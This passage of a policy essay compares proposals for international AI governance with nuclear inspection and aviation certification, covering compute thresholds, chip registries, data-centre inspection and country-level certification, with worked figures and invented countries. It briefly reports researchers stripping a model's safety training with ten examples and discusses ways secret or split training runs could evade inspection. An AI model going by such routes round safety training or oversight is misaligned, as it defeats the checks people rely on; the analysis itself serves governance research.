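Defenders of the IAEA reply that it was supposed to warn governments, and that it did. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration in 1992, fourteen years before its first nuclear test. Britain told the Security Council in 2026 that more than sixty IAEA reports in six years had described Iran's nuclear expansion, according to a United Nations transcript. Grossi has described the reports as "technical facts, not political judgments" (Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*). The four Western governments made the same distinction when they told the Board that the inspectors had done their job and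 it was time for the Board to do its own.

This is a good defence of the agency's work up to June 2025. Governments had years to act on North Korea and Iran, and sometimes used that time badly. It would be unfair to blame inspectors for the Security Council's failure to act in 2003 or the American decision to leave a deal that was working.

The defence is less convincing for the period since. A warning system has to keep receiving information, and the IAEA has been unable to follow Iran's most dangerous material since the strikes, mostly because of decisions made in Washington, Jerusalem and Tehran. The agency can therefore no longer promise an early warning. The defence also assumes that a warning leads to diplomacy or sanctions. Governments can use the same facts to choose targets, and a state that expects this has less reason to let inspectors in.

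The argument hardly applies to ICAO's dispute procedure, which begins only after something has gone wrong. ICAO's safety concern about Russia is a better example of a warning, because ICAO used it to tell every other regulator that the airworthiness of certain aircraft was in doubt while those aircraft were still flying. Any country could act on the warning at its own airports without asking the Security Council. If Iran moved its uranium to a secret plant, the IAEA might well have to learn of it from a foreign intelligence service or another group of exiles, and the Security Council's permanent members would still disagree about what to do.

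## AI proposals since 2023 modelled on nuclear inspection

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an agency like the IAEA for AI. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would eventually have to answer to an international authority that would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They wanted it to focus on the most serious dangers and leave other questions, such as what an AI system may say, to individual countries. The next month, António Guterres said that he favoured the idea, but that only UN member states could create such an agency.

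Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in an interview with the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). Many scholars also have doubts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress how much AI differs from nuclear technology.

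### An agency or a treaty?

People use "an IAEA for AI" to mean either an agency whose staff check what AI developers are doing or a treaty that limits who may build the most powerful systems or buy the chips to train them. In the nuclear case, states make promises under the NPT and the IAEA checks whether they keep them, a division that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also draws. The distinction matters because inspectors without a treaty can go only where a government invites them, as the IAEA found in its first decade.

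Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that such an agency would need access and credibility. Access means knowing where the biggest data centres are, checking that no chips go missing, and making sure that nobody takes a model's weights out on a memory stick. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model.) Credibility means an international staff whom nearly everyone trusts to establish the facts. Brundage favours the idea, but wrote about it while Iran was being bombed, after governments had gone to war even though the IAEA arguably had both access and credibility.

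### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency and a treaty. National regulation would come first. A company would notify its government before any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, and might later need an independent risk assessment or official approval. An International AI Agency would make the national rules consistent and check that countries applied them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and share its benefits.

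Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would first pool their methods, and governments would agree on common standards at international summits. Remote monitoring would follow, then trial inspections of the largest data centres. The IAEA took more than a decade to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections.

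Belfield's proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, is meant to give countries a reason to accept these arrangements. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant, much as the NPT restricts the nuclear exports that countries without safeguards can receive. Every company that makes or sells these chips would report each transfer to a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. If a chip disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible.

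Inspectors might also be able to check the location of later chips. An inspector's computer would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal can travel more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because an ordinary network fault can also cause one.

The plan depends on how few companies can make the chips. Many steps in production have only one to three suppliers, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. By comparison, each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between six and 59 manufacturers. The most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a strict rule would not affect ordinary electronics. Belfield adds that countries can't stockpile these chips for long, because newer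 generations soon make them uncompetitive.

### A treaty with a computing threshold

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. This threshold is a crude first filter, but it works because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because regulators can measure computation before training starts, when the model's capabilities are still unknown.

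The proposals set very different thresholds for the computation used to train a model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ calculations, Tolga Bilge 10²³ and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ as the level above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models. Bilge would also prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

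Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with one threshold and no exemption for an international laboratory. The safety institutes would set the threshold and test every model above it during training, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make sure development stopped. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would identify their customers and report how much computation each used.

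| Question | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | National regulators at first; later the agency, through common standards | States, through a treaty; safety institutes set and revise the threshold |
| Who is bound? | States that join, probably the United States and its allies, and the largest AI companies through national law | States that join, which must include the United States and China; the rules ideally cover military as well as civilian models |
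| Who checks? | National regulators; the agency monitors remotely and may later inspect the largest data centres | Safety institutes test models, private firms audit developers, and an international body may inspect sites |
| Who judges a breach? | The agency certifies a country's regulation; member states can reconsider its access to chips | Safety institutes judge the model; the proposal names no judge of a state |
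| Who imposes the cost? | Chip-exporting states, by refusing to sell | Each state, by stopping development on its own territory |

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is weakest in the bottom two rows. If a government were secretly training a dangerous model, the order to stop would have to come from that same government. They suggest trade and a share in AI's benefits as reasons to join. A country that cheated could presumably lose these, but someone would still have to decide that it had cheated. Belfield's plan has a clearer penalty, because an exporting country can refuse a sale without a Security Council vote, much as a country can close its airspace to an unsafe airline.

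### Which nuclear tools would work on AI?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools, but leaves aside whether the world should copy the agency. The IAEA compares what a state tells it with what its inspectors find and what it learns from other sources, so a false statement may conflict with other evidence. Krawec thinks AI governance should copy this cross-checking.

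Krawec rates a database of published information, which needs no inspectors, as the most feasible tool. The IAEA has one that collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, labels them by country and facility, and ranks their likely relevance. Analysts then check the entries by hand. A research group could build a public version for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without permission from any government or company. It would miss anything unpublished, but people sometimes make secrets public, as exiles did in 2002 when they revealed Iran's plant at Natanz.

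**Declarations.** The IAEA checks whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to AI. An owner's declaration is correct if the data centre is doing what the owner reported, and complete if there is no undeclared data centre. Krawec gives voluntary reports by developers a medium rating, since the leading companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. A compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre gets a low rating. Such a list would be easy enough to write, but no international body yet has the power to demand one.

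Chips should be simpler to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, and none should be missing. An inspector doesn't have to look at every chip, and Belfield suggests checking a random sample. If a company with 100,000 chips had removed or tampered with 3,200 of them, an inspector who checked 93 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 3,200 (1 − 0.968⁹³).

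**Seals and cameras.** The IAEA reports that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals on nuclear material and equipment in 2021. Seals on server cabinets would show whether someone had opened them, and cameras would show whether anyone had carried chips away. Neither would show whether someone had copied the model over a network. Inspectors would also need unbroken coverage. Georgia Tech makes this point about North Korea, where confidence in the record was lost once the seals and cameras were gone.

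Sampling is the inspection tool that carries over worst to AI, because training a model leaves no particles for an inspector to collect. The nearest equivalent is to test the model itself, but this demands more expertise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, while judging what an AI system can do takes about as much skill as its developers have. People with that skill are expensive to hire. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even expert testing has limits, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify that a system is safe.

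Nobody can hide a large data centre in the 24 hours' notice that the Additional Protocol normally gives, but its operator can stop a training run or delete files in minutes. A short-notice visit would therefore be a good way to check the hardware but a poor way to find out what it had been used for. Records that the chips produce automatically, and that the operator can't alter, would be more useful for that.

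Andersson Sundén and colleagues reach a similar view from data on 33 arms control treaties. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. For AI, they propose constant monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, with visits when something looks wrong. They would set up a new organisation to do this, without involving the IAEA.

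### How much training can a data centre do?

An inspector who knows what hardware a data centre contains can estimate the largest model it could train:

**Training computation = chips × calculations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds**

Take an imaginary declared data centre with 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the data centre could perform:

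100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ calculations

That is three times Belfield's threshold and 31 times the EU's. Under the same assumptions, the inspectors' work depends on the threshold chosen.

| Threshold | Time the whole data centre needs to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 25 seconds | 1 |
| 10²³ | 42 minutes | 32 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.9 days | 3,200 |
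| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 32,000 |

An agency could hope to find every group of 32,000 advanced chips in the world, but not every individual chip. A limit of 10²¹ would therefore be almost impossible to verify by inspection, whatever its merits as a safety rule.

The calculation gives the most computing a data centre could have done, but an inspector also has to find out what it did. Suppose the owner reports that the chips spent the whole 90 days answering customers' questions, which uses the same hardware as training. If the inspector knows only that the chips ran at between 35% and 45% of their top speed, the total lies between 2.7 × 10²⁶ and 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The gap of about 7.8 × 10²⁵ is enough for seven secret training runs at the EU's threshold, and inspectors of large plutonium plants face the same problem.

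The AI version of the problem may be easier to solve, because a chip could in principle record exactly how much computation it performs. Most of the uncertainty comes from how little the owner lets the inspector see.

### Secret sites, split training and falling costs

The calculation does not help with undeclared data centres. Supporters of inspection argue that large ones are hard to hide because they need a lot of land, electricity and cooling. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 32,000 chips draws about 45 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the building, infrared cameras can detect its heat, and customs and financial records can show where the chips went. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible check, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, then devices built into the chips.

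A site with 3,200 chips needs only about 4.5 megawatts and would be much harder to spot. Brundage thinks governments could keep track of the world's ten largest data centres, but that tracking the top hundred would be far harder, and the top thousand harder still.

By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months, according to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Run together in one place, they could reach the EU's threshold in less than two months.

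A developer might also divide a training run between several sites. If a treaty required owners to declare any site with more than 10,000 chips, ten sites with 3,200 each could stay below the limit and together perform 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days. This assumes that sending data between sites does not slow the run. If it halved the speed, the run would take 180 days. The obvious remedy is to count chips by owner and customer as well as by site, which is one reason to have cloud companies report each customer's use.

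More efficient training is harder to deal with, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If the amount needed falls to a third each year, a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and 3,600 chips could do in 90 days what had taken 32,000. An unchanged threshold would miss the model. If governments lowered the threshold to keep up, they would have to inspect many more sites each year, including a growing number that pose no danger.

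The threshold would therefore have to be revised often. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to revise it, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have suggested doing so every couple of months. An ordinary treaty amendment would be far too slow, as the enlargement of ICAO's Council showed. ICAO's faster procedure for technical standards would suit an AI threshold better than anything in the IAEA Statute.

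Belfield concedes that the approach loses much of its value if computing power stops being the main source of progress, or if developers learn to spread training widely. Researchers also disagree about whether a threshold should count the computation used after the main training run to refine the model or let it work longer on each answer.

### Once someone publishes the weights

Afina and Lewis argued in 2023 against basing AI governance on nuclear governance, largely because a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, while each new bomb requires more uranium to be mined and enriched. They preferred staged approval of AI products, as for medicines, and an international body to assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.

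Belfield replies that the objection applies to the finished model and not to its training, which takes expensive equipment that inspectors can see, so an agency should act before training begins. This is a good answer for systems that nobody has built yet but a weak one for models whose weights are already public, because people can run those on chips too ordinary for any treaty to cover.

They can also change it cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. This takes too little computing to be caught by any computing threshold. The same attack worked on a model that its developer kept private but let customers adjust, so a ban on publishing weights would not fully solve the problem either.

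Gomes thinks restricting access would drive users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, and would hurt poorer countries that can't train their own models. Gomes instead proposes building safeguards into the hardware that runs the models, under an institution with some of the IAEA's functions. But the chips already in use have no such safeguards, and replacing them would take years.

Inspection of training may still be worthwhile even if it only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. Wasil makes this argument about the most advanced systems, where an agreement would be meant to give researchers time to learn how to control them and so would not have to be permanent. Brundage worries that it might also fail very quickly. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. With AI, the dangerous step might take months,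 or it might take hours, for example if a company switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

### What inspectors might learn

Data centres hold companies' most valuable secrets, and some hold government secrets too. Inspectors might learn how a developer trains its models, who its customers are or how to steal the weights. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in arms control. Commercial secrecy can be as great an obstacle. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

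Belfield would keep inspectors away from the secrets by limiting their job. They would visit only the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. Most monitoring would be remote. For example, an auditor might send a coded problem to a chip that its owner had declared idle. A late answer might mean that the chip was busy with undeclared work, but it would not reveal what that work was.

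Several of these techniques are still at the research stage. Even so, Harack (2025) concludes in *Verification for International AI Governance*, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Harack says that rules for AI in mobile devices, and especially in weapons, face severe political challenges. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that independent auditors could check limits on frontier development. The technical case for inspecting large data centres seems fairly strong, but it is less clear whether a government would admit foreign inspectors to a data centre that also serves its armed forces.

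### Who would be exempt, and who would enforce the rules?

The NPT left five countries free to keep nuclear weapons, and the leading AI countries might want a similar privilege. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a broad AI agreement could give these countries permanent seats or extra votes. Such privileges might persuade them to join, as they did at the IAEA, but would also let them protect themselves.

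Belfield expects an agency made up of the United States and its allies, without China, because the two powers are generally hostile to each other, China objects to American chip controls and Western countries fear espionage. Belfield admits that other countries may see this as unfair, but replies that American export controls already deny China the best chips, while the agreement would at least offer a way to get them. China would probably find this unpersuasive, as the Soviet Union did when the Baruch Plan offered it a share in atomic energy on American terms. An agency without China would also have no inspectors in the country most likely to rival the United States.

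Scholefield and colleagues insist that both the United States and China take part, which is the right condition if the aim is to prevent a race between them. It is also much harder to meet, because their treaty would apply to the two governments' own military projects. The NPT never required this of the five nuclear powers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that an AI agency, like the IAEA, would also depend on the consent of states and lack the power to punish them. The chemical weapons inspectorate has the same limits. Wasil describes how it suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding that Syria had broken the treaty, while Russia's veto in the Security Council blocked anything stronger.

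Belfield replies that most assessments regard the IAEA as remarkably successful. That claim was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, because Iran's uranium is unaccounted for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make the more practical suggestion that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, since they note that states seldom demand an inspection of a country with a powerful friend. Like reports by IAEA inspectors, an automatic trigger would remove the need for one government to accuse another, but it would not settle what happens when the inspected state refuses.

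Refusing to sell chips is the best answer so far. It would work well against a medium-sized importer that wants to stay competitive, but less well against China, which has strong reasons to make its own chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model in January 2025 despite the export controls. Belfield thought in 2024 that an independent supply was years if not decades away, and the threat weakens as that date approaches.

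Withholding equipment or chips would hardly work against the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold them from American companies, but both rely on American military support. An agreement between the two leading powers would therefore depend on each wanting the other's restraint enough to accept limits of its own. In a study summarised by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They consider a similar bargain over AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what they would gain from restraint.

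## AI proposals since 2023 modelled on aviation certification

Because powerful governments are reluctant to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would assess governments and leave them to regulate companies. It would set minimum standards for regulating frontier AI and check whether each country's laws and officials met them. Countries that passed would get a certificate, and members would restrict trade in AI with countries that had none. This approach is called jurisdictional certification because the certificate covers a country's regulatory system rather than any particular company or model.

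### Licences at home, trade restrictions abroad

Countries would have some freedom in how they met the standards. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, each country would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first for any model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand what data and hardware it planned to use. Any company training such models would need a second licence, which would depend on its security and compliance record. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third. They could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers, and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

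The numbers are only examples, but they leave a gap. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed reach 10²⁴ calculations in 29 days, so an operator just below the data-centre limit could still host a training run that needed a licence. A developer who did the run without one would be breaking the law, but the operator would have no duty to report it. A lower data-centre limit would close the gap, but it would also cover many more operators.

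The certificate matters because members would bar imports of AI products from uncertified countries, and of other goods whose supply chains used AI from those countries. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes two versions. In the basic version, each member decides for itself whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, but under the strong version governments would need to make that effort to avoid punishing one. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one or two large markets left, others could drop the requirement.

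None of this needs a treaty. The organization could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and companies. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major governments could start it and use their trade policies to draw in the rest.

### What the plan borrows, and why it leaves out the military

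The plan follows ICAO in auditing national regulators and letting large markets decide how to respond to a failure. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, works in much the same way. It audits its members but can't punish them, though other countries may detain a failing state's ships or turn them away from port. The Financial Action Task Force, known for its money-laundering blacklists, is not based on a treaty. It judges results as well as laws, checking each country against 11 outcomes that effective rules should produce.

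Trager and colleagues offer two figures as evidence that such systems work, though neither proves much. The first is that about 76% of countries complied with the Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. The second is that air accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. However, aircraft improved enormously over that period, and ICAO's compulsory audits began only in 1999.

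Trager and colleagues' plan excludes AI that a government builds under its own authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They argued that private companies were building most of the leading models. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. The main AI countries were also discussing civilian rules already, while arms control tends to be slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues still expected civilian rules to influence armed forces, because military technology depends on civilian supply chains.

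The Chicago Convention similarly exempts military aircraft, but military AI is harder to separate from civilian AI. A government could put a project under military command, which would remove it from the regulator's authority, and later release the same model for civilian use.

### Standards, help and the example of ICAO

Earlier in 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues outlined a looser body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, as one of four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. It would set safety standards and help countries apply them. It might also monitor compliance, with methods ranging from collecting countries' own reports to auditing regulators or inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues warned that governments would find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

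Ho and colleagues also acknowledged that international standards take a long time to write, and that a model at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and available everywhere. Countries would also need a reason to take part, so they suggested import restrictions, comparing them to the way states bar flights from places without "ICAO-certification". The comparison is loose, because ICAO publishes audit results and lets each state decide what to do about them, whereas the IAIO would itself declare that a country had passed or failed. Because trade would depend on that decision, governments would have strong reasons to fight over who made it.

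The ICAO chapter in Microsoft's 2024 volume, by David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, helps explain when such a system works. Governments agree on the aims and leave most of the detail to technical experts, who work in a less political setting. This works well for safety because every country wants to prevent crashes. ICAO has had more trouble with aircraft emissions, where countries disagree about how fast to act and who should pay. The EU lost patience and developed its own scheme covering foreign airlines, and China and Russia did not join the first phase of ICAO's compromise.

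Heffernan and Schwartz do not apply this to AI, but it seems to imply that certification should work better for dangers that nearly all governments want to reduce, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, than for matters such as privacy. Julia Morse, who wrote a comparative chapter in the same volume, recommends leaving enforcement to outsiders when the risks are clear but some countries may not follow the rules. She cautions that the outsiders need their own reasons to punish violations, and suggests leaving military AI for later. Microsoft's opening chapter also borrows smaller features of aviation, suggesting that government AI safety institutes could work with outside experts as ICAO's technical panels do, and that developers could notify their governments of highly capable models much as owners register aircraft.

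### One certified country, one struggling and one that refuses

Suppose the IAIO exists and three invented countries trade with one another. Arvania has two large AI developers, a chip maker and a well-staffed regulator. Belmora has one small AI company and wants to join, but its regulator has only four staff. Corvia has a large developer and refuses any audit.

The auditors read Arvania's law and ask for the files on three recent licences. The files show that officials checked the developers' hardware records and delayed one release until the developer fixed a fault, so Arvania gets its certificate.

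Belmora has copied the IAIO's model law almost word for word. But its regulator licensed the company's only large model, which reads medical scans, in two days and without any testing, so the auditors fail Belmora on supervision. Real countries have related problems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that few of them had placed binding duties on model developers, and that enforcement powers generally belonged to bodies other than those responsible for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) distinguishes between rules and action when it grades countries on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A country with only specific policies for agents gets a B, while an A or the top grade, S, also requires regulatory action.

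Belmora can now ask the IAIO for help. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies for countries that can't afford to do it themselves. Its specialists would examine the scanning company, and Belmora would remain responsible for punishing any violation. ICAO and its members gave the Kyrgyz Republic similar help after a 2016 audit. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and Britain, France and Singapore donated courses. Suppose Belmora needs a year to arrange monitoring and pass a second audit.

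During that year Arvania bars the scanning product. The company loses $40 million in sales although it has broken no rule, and Arvania's hospitals spend an extra $10 million on a rival's product. A downgrade in the American aviation ratings is less severe because it does not affect existing routes. Mexican airlines kept their existing routes while Mexico worked to regain the top rating, from May 2021 to September 2023. The IAIO's members could similarly exempt AI products already on sale, but then the ban would not protect against a dangerous product that reached the market before the audit.

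Corvia's developer loses $100 million a year in sales in Arvania. The ban also affects a Corvian car maker that uses the developer's AI to design brakes. The car maker spends $30 million switching to Arvanian AI so it can keep selling cars in Arvania, and the developer loses a customer at home. Arvania also stops selling chips to Corvia.

| Who pays | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belmora's scanning company | $40 million, for one year | Its regulator failed the audit |
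| Arvania's hospitals | $10 million, for one year | They have to buy a dearer product |
| Corvia's developer | $100 million a year, plus the car maker's business | Its government refuses an audit |
| Corvia's car maker | $30 million, once | It has to replace its AI system |
| Arvania's chip maker | $300 million a year | Its government stops exports to Corvia |

The figures are invented, but the situation in the last row would be a real problem. The chip maker, which operates in a country that did everything right, would surely lobby for an exemption. Arvania could grant one under the basic version, but under the strong version doing so would put its own certificate at risk. Belmora would face a similar temptation once certified, because it might prefer to keep buying cheap Corvian AI.

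Corvia might complain that the ban is protectionism. Trager and colleagues reply that trade law permits measures needed to protect life, health or essential security, provided they aren't arbitrary or a disguised barrier to trade. A shared international standard would make the ban easier to defend on these grounds. They admit it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI.

### An AI model does not need permission to land

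A Corvian airliner needs Arvania's permission to land and is visible to officials on the runway, but Corvia's AI can reach Arvania over the internet unnoticed at the border. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls would have to adapt.

A ban could still work against commercial sales, because a developer that wants contracts with banks and hospitals needs to operate legally. It would be much less effective against a free service that people reach through a server abroad. It would be almost useless against a model whose weights Corvia's developer has published, because the developer would have no Arvanian sales to lose.

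Tracing AI through a supply chain would also be difficult, since a brake designed with Corvian AI looks like any other brake. Similarly, in the timber trade, nobody can tell by looking at a plank whether it came from a well-managed forest, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies the businesses that trade the wood as well as the forests. A comparable system for AI might have to cover every engineering firm that used a model, and a large part of the appeal of certifying countries is that it avoids checking so many businesses.

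### Unsettled tests

Aviation regulators broadly agree on how to test a wing or an engine. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree much more about what an AI evaluation should measure, and that what an audit before release needs to cover keeps shifting because AI abilities change quickly. The IAIO's auditors could establish that Belmora's regulator had carried out the required tests, but they could not be sure that a model that passed was safe.

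Trager and colleagues propose starting with standards on which governments already agree. Some of these, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, require little secret knowledge. Other standards are harder to write without revealing secrets. If a developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold should fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ calculations, but explaining why could give away the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country could recommend the lower threshold without giving its reasons, much as governments pass intelligence to the IAEA without naming their sources. The other members would then have to trust a government whose own companies might benefit from the change. Regulators might do better to estimate efficiency from models' test scores and the computing power used to train them, since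 they could do this without knowing the method.

*Beyond Training* (2026), which concerns the governance of AI models in use, notes that aviation accepts some failures and invests heavily in learning from each one. It considers incident reporting the most useful part of the aviation system to copy. This is good advice for faults that recur and cause limited harm, but it does not help much with a model that could help start an epidemic, where lessons from the first failure might come too late. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits ICAO and the shipping agency with making international transport safer, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

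### When the strongest country fails the audit

Certification puts pressure on countries that need access to another country's market. In the data that Trager and colleagues used, the United States and Britain produced 24 of the 36 significant AI systems of 2022, and China produced three. If the United States failed an audit, a small country would probably gain little by banning American AI, just as it would gain little by banning American aircraft.

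A host country can also apply the same pressure to importing countries, as the United States did in 2026 when it imposed a licence requirement that limited foreign access to one company's frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for the more specialised model on 26 June, and that international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails. A country that depends on such models cannot easily threaten to ban their import.

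Trager and colleagues reply that the leading countries have their own reasons to join, since they want to sell abroad under consistent rules and don't want rivals to attract companies by lowering safety standards. Reserved seats on the IAIO's board, like those at the IAEA, might reassure them. Trager and colleagues accept that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. Certification could probably bring in medium-sized countries whose companies need foreign customers, but the United States and China would join only if they wanted the rules for themselves.

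### Adding inspectors for the largest data centres

Belfield also notes that the IAEA is backed by the NPT, while ICAO, the shipping agency and the Task Force have no comparable treaty behind them. A country that stayed outside the IAIO would have made no commitments and could train any model it liked.

Trager and colleagues' original plan contains a partial answer, because its optional ban on selling chips to uncertified countries would work much like Belfield's chip agreement. But the ban would not prohibit anyone from building a dangerous system. Belfield sees certifying countries and monitoring individual projects as parts of a spectrum rather than as opposites.

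Several proposals fall between the ICAO and IAEA models. Hatz found a number that combine functions of both organisations with those of international scientific bodies. Trager and colleagues' plan could go further than the ICAO model, since it allows for a chip registry and for making access to trade conditional on the IAIO or a leading country monitoring companies. A simple mixture would leave most companies to national regulators but require every certified country to admit international inspectors to its largest data centres.

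Suppose that Arvania has 300 data centres above the licensing limit. Five hold 200,000 chips each, and the other 295 hold an average of 2,000. Inspectors who visited only those five would cover 1 million of 1.59 million chips, or 63%. They could check for hidden rooms during construction, a practice that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes from the IAEA, and compare their findings with the records of specialised equipment suppliers. Arvania's own regulator would supervise the other 295. The inspectors would catch the biggest training runs, but a site with 2,000 chips could still perform 10²⁴ calculations in about two weeks, and oversight of those smaller sites would depend on an honest national regulator.

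The mixture also brings back the risk of spreading technical secrets, which the IAIO was supposed to avoid. Trager and colleagues left oversight of the leading developers to their own governments because they thought international scrutiny would probably spread such secrets. Restricting the inspectors to hardware would reduce the risk but also limit what they could learn. National regulators would still have to judge whether a model was dangerous, and the IAIO's auditors would have to decide whether to believe them.

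Audits of regulators also depend less on unfinished techniques, since an auditor can already read a licensing file. One unfinished technique is metering computation on the chip, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers not yet good enough for governance.

For a mixed system, Gomes instead proposes suspending certification after sustained non-compliance, which would restrict the offender's ability to connect with computing infrastructure inside the system. Unlike an import ban, this would not depend on customs officers, but it would not affect people running a published model on their own machines. Gomes also cites a 2025 plan by Robinson for a UN-convened agency. It would begin with immediate talks between the United States and China and aim for a first version by 2028.

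A mixed system would still rely on trade to punish a powerful member. If Arvania refused to let inspectors into one of its five largest data centres, it could lose its certificate, and Belmora would then have to decide whether to stop buying from the country that supplies most of its AI.

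## What governments have accepted for AI, from 2023 to December 2026

Arvania and Belmora are invented countries. No real government has agreed to let an international body inspect its data centres or certify its AI regulator. Since 2023 governments have mostly signed non-binding declarations. The main exception is a treaty under which each party supervises itself.

### Early declarations and one treaty

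In November 2023 Britain held a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that they would cooperate on studying the risks. The declaration contains no binding duties, outside checks or penalties, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, accepted the same description of the problem by signing it.

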